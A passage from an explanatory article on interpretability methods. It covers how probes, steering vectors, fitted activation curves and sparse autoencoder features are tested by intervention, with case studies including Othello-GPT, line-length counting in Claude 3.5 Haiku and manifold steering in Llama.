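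The same rule applies when a researcher carries directions from model A to model B. Suppose a matrix M maps activations from A to B, up to an added constant, and N maps them from B to A. A steering direction δ is a displacement, so it becomes Mδ in model B. A detector w has to score B's activations as if they had first been mapped back to A, so it becomes Nᵀw.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text for all six ordered pairs of models, which gave 12 comparisons across truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred detectors kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own detector. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own, and in 11 of the 12 comparisons they kept less than the detector did. When they moved detectors into Gemma using the rule for steering directions, performance fell to between −10% and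 17%.

The evidence that detectors transfer better is suggestive at most. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The detection scores were close to their maximum, which hides losses. On a scale without that ceiling, detectors kept 65% to 79% of their score and did better in nine comparisons instead of 11. All the comparisons use the same three models. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so they may account for some of the lost steering effect.

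### Controlling the output language

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found a direction that controls output language in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each layer, he ran PCA on activations from sentences in two languages and chose the component that best separated the languages relative to the spread within each. In layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, adding this direction to activations for English prompts made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same size.

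Srivastav also removed the direction from activations that would normally produce Chinese. The share of Chinese characters stayed close to its usual 89.0% when he removed the direction in early or middle layers. Removing it in the last layer lowered the share to 17.6%, and the model fell back to English. He concludes that removing the direction "does not completely erase language identity" and that the direction is part of a broader representation. Steering with the direction was therefore enough to change the language, even though most layers did not depend on it alone.

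The mean difference does not always steer best. In the same study, with pushes of equal size in Qwen 3.5-2B, the PCA direction switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases and the mean difference in 11.2%. For Chinese to English, the rates were 47.5% and 25.2%. These rates are averages over settings that included many weak ones, so they are much lower than the best result in layer 18.

Changing the language sometimes damaged other behaviour. On 200 school science questions, moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered its accuracy from 92% to 80.5%, mostly because the model gave more answers in an invalid format. Under strong steering, the model always reasoned in Chinese but gave no valid answers.

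### Choosing between conflicting instructions

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's. For example, the developer's system prompt might require an answer in JSON while the user asks for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of such conflicts.

The researchers looked for directions that predict which side the model will follow. Averaged over the two outcomes, accuracy was 81% for the mean difference, 92% for a trained linear probe, and 97% for a covariance-adjusted direction computed in the same way as the discriminant. But a classifier that knew only the type of conflict and how the instructions were worded reached 80%, so the mean difference was barely more accurate than a prediction from those two facts alone. The three directions were also very different. The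 mean difference had an average absolute cosine of 0.02 with the covariance-adjusted direction and 0.07 with the trained probe.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to make the model follow the system prompt in four kinds of conflict. They counted only coherent answers, because in one setting the model appeared to comply 27.6% of the time even though 98.3% of its answers were repetition loops.

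| Direction added in steering | System prompt followed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Covariance-adjusted direction | 15.6% |
| Probe for one kind of conflict, moderate strength | 11–26% |
| Average of the four probes, same strength | 39.5% |
| Average of the four probes, best strength | 53.0% |

The covariance-adjusted direction separated the outcomes best but hardly changed them, and it caused refusals and repetition. It included almost no correction of the kind λ provides, so it is near the extreme detector end of Sadeghi and Becker's range, where steering for truthfulness also had little effect.

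The most effective direction was an average of probes, none of which did well alone. Each probe may have picked up details of its own kind of conflict, and averaging may have reduced these while keeping what the probes had in common. The study did not steer with the mean difference, so it doesn't show whether that would have worked better. It also tested steering in only one model. The average probe failed in two of the eight arrangements, including one where the system prompt asked for JSON and the user asked for plain text.

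### Can steering confirm a probe?

If steering with a probe's weights has no effect, the network may still use the concept, because much of the probe's direction may only cancel unrelated variation, as in the heartbeat example. A researcher can check this by steering with the pattern Σ_h w or the mean difference instead, scaled so that the side effect is the same size.

A layer that works well for detecting a concept can also work poorly for steering it. In LLaMA, the best truthfulness detector scored 96% in layer 14 and 94% in layer 28. Steering along the mean difference changed the answers' relative log probability by 0.33 in layer 14 but only 0.01 in layer 28, even though the budget allowed a larger side effect in layer 28.

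*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found similarly large differences between concepts. Steering with the mean difference raised the probability of the intended answer by up to 0.77 for continents, but typically by less than 0.01 for whether a number is odd or even. The paper attributes such failures to directions that barely affect the scores of the relevant words, and notes that a model may instead encode the concept nonlinearly.

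In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) propose intervention as a general test of whether a method has interpreted an activation correctly. In simple tasks, such as making a model mention a given topic, probes and steering vectors did worse than the logit lens, which interprets an activation by the words that activation would make likely. The researchers suspect that the probes had learned coincidences in their training data. But the logit lens, like HDMI, pushes the activation directly towards the target words, so its advantage is weak evidence of which features the model normally uses.

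A successful test has to show an effect specific to the direction, because any push may be enough to change an uncertain answer. In the "I don't know" experiment, random directions with the same side effect converted 7% of LLaMA's inconsistent errors and 9% of Qwen's, so a researcher should subtract this baseline before attributing the effect to the probe's direction. The edit may also change other concepts. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) found that, at the last layer, directly adding a probe's weights disturbed other concepts more than a method that accounts for the geometry of the output probabilities. This concern is related to the causal inner product.

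Even a large and specific effect doesn't identify the variable the network itself uses, because many directions can have the same effect, as with DAS in the toy network. In Gemma, the sentiment directions transferred from LLaMA and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean-difference direction, yet they steered 72% and 70% as strongly as that direction did. A researcher who tested only one of these directions could have taken it for Gemma's representation of sentiment.

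## How are the two approaches combined in practice?

Researchers usually combine geometry and intervention in a loop. They look for structure in the activations, predict how editing that structure should change the output, and test the prediction alongside controls. If the prediction fails, or if a simpler description works equally well, they revise their description of the structure.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

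In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "D3, E3", without the board or the rules, yet the network's top choice for the next move was legal 99.99% of the time. When they retrained it without any of the games that start with one of the four possible openings, its top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it had not simply memorised games.

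Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from Othello-GPT's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks got 1.7% wrong in the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

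They then used the nonlinear probe to edit the network's activations. To turn a disc from white to black, they adjusted the activations along the probe's gradient until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this in each later layer, because those layers otherwise partly restored the original colour from unedited information. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so if the new board allowed ten moves, the network's ten most likely moves should be exactly those ten. The network averaged 2.72 errors per board with unedited activations and 0.12 with edited ones, counting both illegal moves among its top moves and legal moves missing from them. The edits even worked for boards that no legal game can reach.

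Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise, instead of "black" or "white". Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% with the colour labels.

An example with a two-number activation shows why the labels matter. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does.

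| Player to move | Label | Activation (m, t) | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | (1, 1) | Black |
| Black | Yours | (−1, 1) | White |
| White | Mine | (1, −1) | White |
| White | Yours | (−1, −1) | Black |

A linear probe can read "mine" or "yours" from the first coordinate. But no straight line separates the two black points from the two white ones, because colour depends on the product of m and t. A researcher who probes only for colour would conclude that the representation is nonlinear, although each coordinate is a yes-or-no variable.

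Nanda and colleagues also replaced the gradient edits with a single vector addition in each layer. Adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for a square changed its disc from "yours" to "mine", with 0.10 errors per board, about the same as the nonlinear edits. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction gave 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method. The original interventions correctly showed that the network uses the board, but their success was not evidence that the representation is nonlinear. Whose turn it is doesn't vary within a single move, so the nonlinear probe's gradient may have pushed the activation in much the same direction as the "mine" vector.

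The 75% accuracy for colour could also have misled researchers, because a probe that recognised every empty square (about 53% of squares) and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used a more careful baseline, which took into account where discs had been placed but ignored flips. Adding the network's activations to this baseline did not improve accuracy for colour, but it improved accuracy for "mine" and "yours" by 18 percentage points. The linear colour probe had therefore found nothing that required the network to work out which discs had flipped.

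Further tests supported the new description. Some attention heads drew only on the current player's moves and others only on the opponent's, which makes sense if the network labels discs relative to the player. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for other copies of the board by deleting the two directions a probe used for each square and training a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three labels, so the layer held no second linear copy. The paper concludes that the board representation is unique, but the test could not detect nonlinear copies or copies in other layers.

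Even so, the board representation does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the network had often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares remain empty. Editing the board representation late in the game still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network can therefore respond to the board representation even in positions where it normally seems to identify legal moves without needing all of it.

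The earlier probes treat each of the 64 squares separately. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) revises the geometry again by treating squares and colours as distinct concepts and looking for structure that the separate directions share.

### How a language model tracks the length of a line

Researchers studying Othello-GPT knew from the start that the board was a sensible thing to look for. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder search, for how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, decides where to end a line in text with a fixed line width. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so its input doesn't directly give the number of characters. In the paper's main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the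 next word, "aluminum" with its full stop and the space before it, needs ten, so the model should start a new line.

The researchers' first attempts at probing and patching went badly. They had not distinguished the number of characters so far in the line from the line width, had not expected the model to store the width only at the line breaks, and had started by probing for a single direction. Features from a type of sparse autoencoder gave them a better starting point. Ten features responded to different stretches of a line. One, for example, was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65.

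Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance of these averages, which lay along a twisting curve resembling a helix. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. This is possible because a curve can wind while moving steadily in one direction. On the helix (cos i, sin i, i), for example, the last coordinate gives the count i exactly, although the points don't lie on a line.

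A curve is useful because it can keep 150 counts distinct without very long vectors. If the counts lay along a line from the origin, one unit apart, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths. The curve also rippled, so the similarity between two counts fell as the counts got further apart, rose again, and then fell. The researchers reproduced this pattern with a simple simulation in which points in six dimensions attract their neighbours and repel all the others. The ripples are therefore expected in any similar packing problem and, like the waves that PCA finds in smooth noise, are not evidence of a separate rhythm in the model.

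The geometry suggested a mechanism for detecting the end of a line. An attention head weights earlier positions using dot products between transformed activations. Suppose each character corresponds to 2 degrees on a circle, and a head rotates the current count by 10 degrees before comparing it with the line width. A width of 50 lies at 100 degrees, so the match is perfect at 45 characters (90 + 10 = 100), while at 20 characters the cosine is only 0.64. The head therefore responds most strongly when five characters remain, and the same rotation works for any width. With one-dimensional representations, the dot product would be the count times the width, which has no peak near the end of the line.

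Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. In the model's residual stream, the directions for count and width had a cosine of at most about 0.25. After one of these "boundary heads" transformed them, the cosine was close to 1 when the count was slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. One boundary head on its own responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so after finding the first, the researchers predicted that there had to be others with different offsets. They found them, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguished all the distances in the relevant range.

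Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it is too long and the model should start a new line. The researchers derived such a boundary from average activations and used it to score cases. A random case that needed a line break scored higher than a random one that didn't 91% of the time.

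### Testing the line-length mechanism

The researchers first deleted the main directions of the count curve from an early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same size.

They then changed the count in the "aluminum" example. If μ_c is the average activation for a count of c, the edited activation is

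h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

Editing the character count within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model started a new line. The researchers edited the last two tokens together and kept their counts six characters apart, as in the original text. A similar edit to the number of characters remaining also worked.

These edits show that position within the subspace matters, but they use only points on the curve, so they don't show how the model would respond to points elsewhere in the subspace. The evidence that the curve's shape matters therefore comes mainly from the analysis of the attention heads.

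One test avoided unnatural activations by changing only the input. The researchers had noticed that in other kinds of text, some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which is a separator in code diffs and can mark where to start counting. They predicted that inserting "@@" in the "aluminum" example, without changing the length of the line, would disrupt the count. It did, and the heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break.

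Most of the 180 other two-character strings tested for comparison only moderately changed the probability of a line break, which was originally 0.79, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few that greatly disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code or separators. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to change the prediction more. This is persuasive because the proposed mechanism explained both the effect and which strings were likely to cause it.

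The account leaves out some parts of the task, including how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width and how it handles words made of several tokens. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the setup in open models and found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. It also found features tuned to particular positions in the line, but automatically generated feature descriptions often missed their role in counting.

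### Fitting curves to activations and outputs

Gurnee and colleagues moved activations from one count to another without comparing routes. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, tests whether an edit should follow a curve or go straight between its endpoints. Most of its experiments use layer 28 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B.

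The researchers asked questions with answers from an ordered set, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The four tasks involved weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each task, they reduced the activations at the last token to 64 principal components and averaged them by correct answer, so all questions whose answer is Wednesday gave one average. They then drew a smooth curve through these averages, closing it into a loop for weekdays and months.

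They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. Taking the square root of every probability puts these lists on a sphere of radius 1, because the squares of the roots add up to 1. The distance between two outputs p and q is then the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2,

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that share no possible answer. The averages for the seven days formed a loop here too, because the model gave most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to its neighbours.

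Wurgaft and colleagues first compared distances without intervening. Distances along the activation curve correlated strongly with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances between activations correlated less strongly. The first two rows of the table give these correlations, and the other rows give the steering results.

| Measurement | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
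| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Energy of outputs, curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Energy of outputs, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Fit to the activation curve, path found from outputs (R²) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Fit to the activation curve, straight path (R²) | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

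Part of the correlation for letters and ages comes from how the curves were fitted. Both curves for ages pass through the values in order from 10 to 100, so 20 is further from 60 than from 40 on each curve, whatever the model has learned. Even if each curve had ninety steps with lengths drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the distances along the two curves would typically have a correlation well above 0.9. Straight-line distances don't have to follow this order. The intervention results are therefore better evidence that the curve matters.

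### From Monday to Thursday

Seven days on a circle of radius 1 show why the route might matter. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Tuesday is at about 51, Wednesday at 103 and Thursday at 154. The halfway point along the circle is at 77 degrees, between Tuesday and Wednesday. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is at the same angle, but only

cos 77.1° ≈ 0.22

from the centre. The table gives its distance from each day.

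| Day | Distance from the straight midpoint | Distance from the curved midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, Wednesday | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Monday, Thursday | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| Friday, Sunday | 1.15 | 1.80 |
| Saturday | 1.22 | 2.00 |

Saturday is more than four times as far as Tuesday from the curved midpoint, but only about one and a half times as far from the straight midpoint. If later layers choose a day by its distance from the activation, the model's prediction should be uncertain halfway along the straight path, with Tuesday and Wednesday slightly more likely than the other days.

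Llama's outputs departed further from the natural order of the days. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation through 50 points on each path and averaged the outputs over 16 questions. On the curved path, probability passed steadily from each day to the next. On the straight path, it often jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. The flat circle doesn't predict these jumps, so they probably depend on other dimensions of the activations or on how later layers process unusual activations.

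To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers found the closest point q on the output curve for each output p and computed

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ).

Suppose the probabilities for Monday to Thursday are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, while the closest natural output has 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The sum is about 0.71, so the distance is about 0.35. Identical outputs have a distance of 0. Adding up the distances along a path gives its "energy". Straight paths had 2.6 to 3.0 times as much energy as curved ones.

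However, the two paths also differed in how much of the activation the researchers replaced. On the straight path, they replaced the entire activation at the last token, while on the curved path they replaced only its top 64 principal components and kept the rest from the original question. This may explain some of the difference in energy, and a fairer test would replace the same components on both paths.

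### Starting from the outputs

The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve, such as one where the most likely answer changes gradually from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line and adjusted ten control points in the first 32 principal components to bring the model's outputs closer to the targets. Its objective did not use the activation curve.

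The resulting paths bent towards that curve. For weekdays, the R² of the fit rose from 0.42 for the straight path to 0.77. The improvement for ages was smaller, from 0.24 to 0.47. This is stronger evidence than the distance correlations because the search could have produced the right outputs from activations away from the curve.

Two details of the method make agreement with the activation curve more likely. The score excludes any movement outside the few directions that account for 99% of the activation curve's variance. In three of the four tasks, the researchers also penalised paths whose activation vectors were much longer or shorter than those at the endpoints. On a circle centred at the origin, this penalty alone would push a straight path outwards, towards the circle. They did not use the penalty in the weekday task, so it can't explain that result.

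The method also worked on surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave Llama a 2,048-word sequence generated by a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model's activations came to reflect the grid. Moving the activations along one direction of a fitted surface changed the predicted row and barely affected the column, and moving them along the other did the reverse. The method also worked for a 9-by-9 cylinder.

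They also tested a small network that predicts the next image of a car on a hill. Distances along the activation and output curves were correlated at 0.99, but this is weak evidence because they calculated the "output" probabilities from the distances between activations. The images are more informative. Along the curved path, the car moved smoothly up the hill, while the straight path produced blurred or ambiguous cars before the car jumped to its destination.

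### What manifold steering needs in advance

To fit these curves, Wurgaft and colleagues had to know the correct answer to each question and usually the order of the possible answers. For weekdays and months, they instead took the order from the angle in the first two principal components. The researchers chose tasks where the model's outputs reflect the concept, so that a model answering "Wednesday" also gives some probability to Tuesday and Thursday. Concepts such as refusal or persuasion have no obvious order of values, and a single next word may reveal little about them. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and note that they have not tested whether the method can control intermediate steps in a computation.

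The concern about intermediate steps applies to their own examples. Llama has probably computed the answer by layer 28, so moving its activation around the weekday loop changes which answer it gives but doesn't show how it added four days to Monday. Natural-looking outputs along the loop could come from the ordinary addition that Feucht and colleagues found in this model, or from many other methods. A low energy score also doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, because an edit can stay near natural activations and still use one.

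The energy score also depends on what the researcher counts as natural. The output curve passes through the averages for the seven days, but the fitting method determines its shape between them. If the model rarely produces the outputs in those gaps, a path could get a low score for following the interpolation rather than the model's usual behaviour.

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest using positions on fitted manifolds as the units of causal analysis. This would allow curved variables while excluding many of the alignment maps that are flexible enough to match a network to almost any algorithm. It wouldn't exclude the misleading map for x₁ and x₂ in the XOR example from the discussion of causal abstraction, because that map produced only natural activations.

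### When a straight path gives the right average

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a task where it is easier to define what else an edit should preserve. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution. The activations moved along one curve when the mean changed and the standard deviation stayed at 100, and along another when the standard deviation changed and the mean stayed fixed.

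Sarfati and colleagues then tried to change the predicted mean from 300 to 500. They took the vector from the average activation for a mean of 300 to the average for 700 and added half of it. The predictions did reach a mean of 500, but they were much too spread out. Moving along the curve instead kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. For comparison, an equal mixture of the two original distributions would also have a mean of 500, but its standard deviation would be

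√(100² + 200²) ≈ 224.

A researcher who checked only the mean would have missed the side effect.

A wide prediction can be natural for this model. When the numbers in a list jumped from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predictions became wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight path therefore produced an output that was wrong for a stable list but that the model might produce in another situation. Whether an edit is off-manifold depends on which situations the researcher used to fit the manifold.

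Sarfati and colleagues also trained a family of linear probes to distinguish the means, and their accuracy ranged from 87% in the first layer to 99% in the last. Neighbouring probes had similar weights, and interpolating between the probes for 300 and 400 approximated the one for 350. A probe trained to distinguish two nearby means worked progressively worse further along the curve. So a concept can be linearly readable at every point in its range even if no single direction works for the whole range.

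Steering along the difference between two probes again made the predictions too wide. Moving gradually through the whole family kept the standard deviation roughly constant, but only between means of about 300 and 500. Adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the standard deviation did not reproduce the activations when both varied together, so an edit that works for the mean at one standard deviation may need adjusting at another. The experiments used only numerical lists, where the researchers knew the true distribution. Finding such coordinates in ordinary language would be harder.

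### Can sparse autoencoders find the curves?

All these curve-fitting methods require a researcher to choose the concept first. Sparse autoencoders don't, but each of their features is a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a sparse autoencoder is applied to a curved representation.

They distinguish three outcomes. In "capture", a small, fixed group of features covers the flat region that contains the curve, and all of them are active at every point. In "shattering", each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, such as a single day of the week. In "dilution", many features overlap, and no small group is enough to reconstruct the curve. All three can reconstruct the activations accurately, so reconstruction error does not distinguish them.

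The researchers first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The autoencoder captured the shapes best when it used about four features for each data point. With fewer or more, its features were less useful for reconstructing individual shapes.

They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each known curve, they added the most useful features one at a time and measured how much of the curve's variance the group explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of features passed the number of dimensions the curve occupied, so these autoencoders were diluting the curves. On the curve for calendar years, some features tracked the last digit and became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

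Steering with one feature can be ineffective or unreliable, partly because the feature may cover only a small stretch of a curve. Making it more active then pushes the activation away from the curve instead of along it. Describing that feature alone also misses the curve as a whole. In the line-length study, the ten features together approximated the curve of counts well, but none represented the count by itself.

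To recover the groups, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which features are active together. They recorded each feature as sᵢ = 1 when active and −1 when inactive, then fitted the model

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum is over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the remaining link between two features. A positive J means that they tend to be active together, and a negative one that they tend to exclude each other. Strong negative links matter too, because features for different days belong to the same curve even though they are rarely active at the same time.

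In a test with only three features for each concept (colours, weekdays and temperature), these links gave clearer groups than the angles between the features' directions. Applied to a whole autoencoder, the method found known groups and a new one that seemed to represent uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. The study's steering experiments moved activations between averages for known concepts. They are evidence that those curves affect the output, but an intervention would still have to test whether the new group does.

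### A working checklist

A useful geometric claim predicts what an edit should change and what it should leave unchanged. Researchers should record both predictions before the intervention and test the edit on examples they did not use to find the structure. If the edit fails, they should check the labels, token position and layer before concluding that the network does not use the concept. Othello-GPT's representation of the board looked nonlinear because of the labels used to probe it, and the first probes for line width missed it partly because the model stored it only at line breaks.

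| Geometric claim | Intervention | Control |
|---|---|---|
| These labels match the network's variable | Add the same vector in contexts where the labels make different predictions. Adding "mine" should make a disc black on black's turn and white on white's turn | A probe that uses only simple features of the input |
| A direction carries the concept | Move activations along it and look for the specific outputs that the new value requires | Random directions with equal side effects |
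| A subspace carries the concept | Replace only the part in the subspace, then replace only the rest | A random subspace of the same size, and outputs that should stay the same |
| The curve matters, not just the subspace around it | Compare a path along the curve with a straight path between the same endpoints | Replace the same components on both paths |
| Points between known values are meaningful | Fit the curve without one value, then check whether that value's output appears where the curve predicts | A curve through the same values in a shuffled order |
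| Distances along the curve are meaningful | Move equal distances from several starting points and compare the changes in output | Curves with the same order but random step lengths |
| An attention head compares two curves | Change the value on one curve and predict when the head will respond most strongly | Other heads in the same layer, and an edit to the input that should have the same effect |
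| A group of features forms one curve | Move the whole group along the proposed curve | Single features, and random groups that are active equally often |

After an edit passes the relevant tests, the researcher can check it for hidden pathways by clamping later neurons to their natural ranges, as Liu and Chen did.
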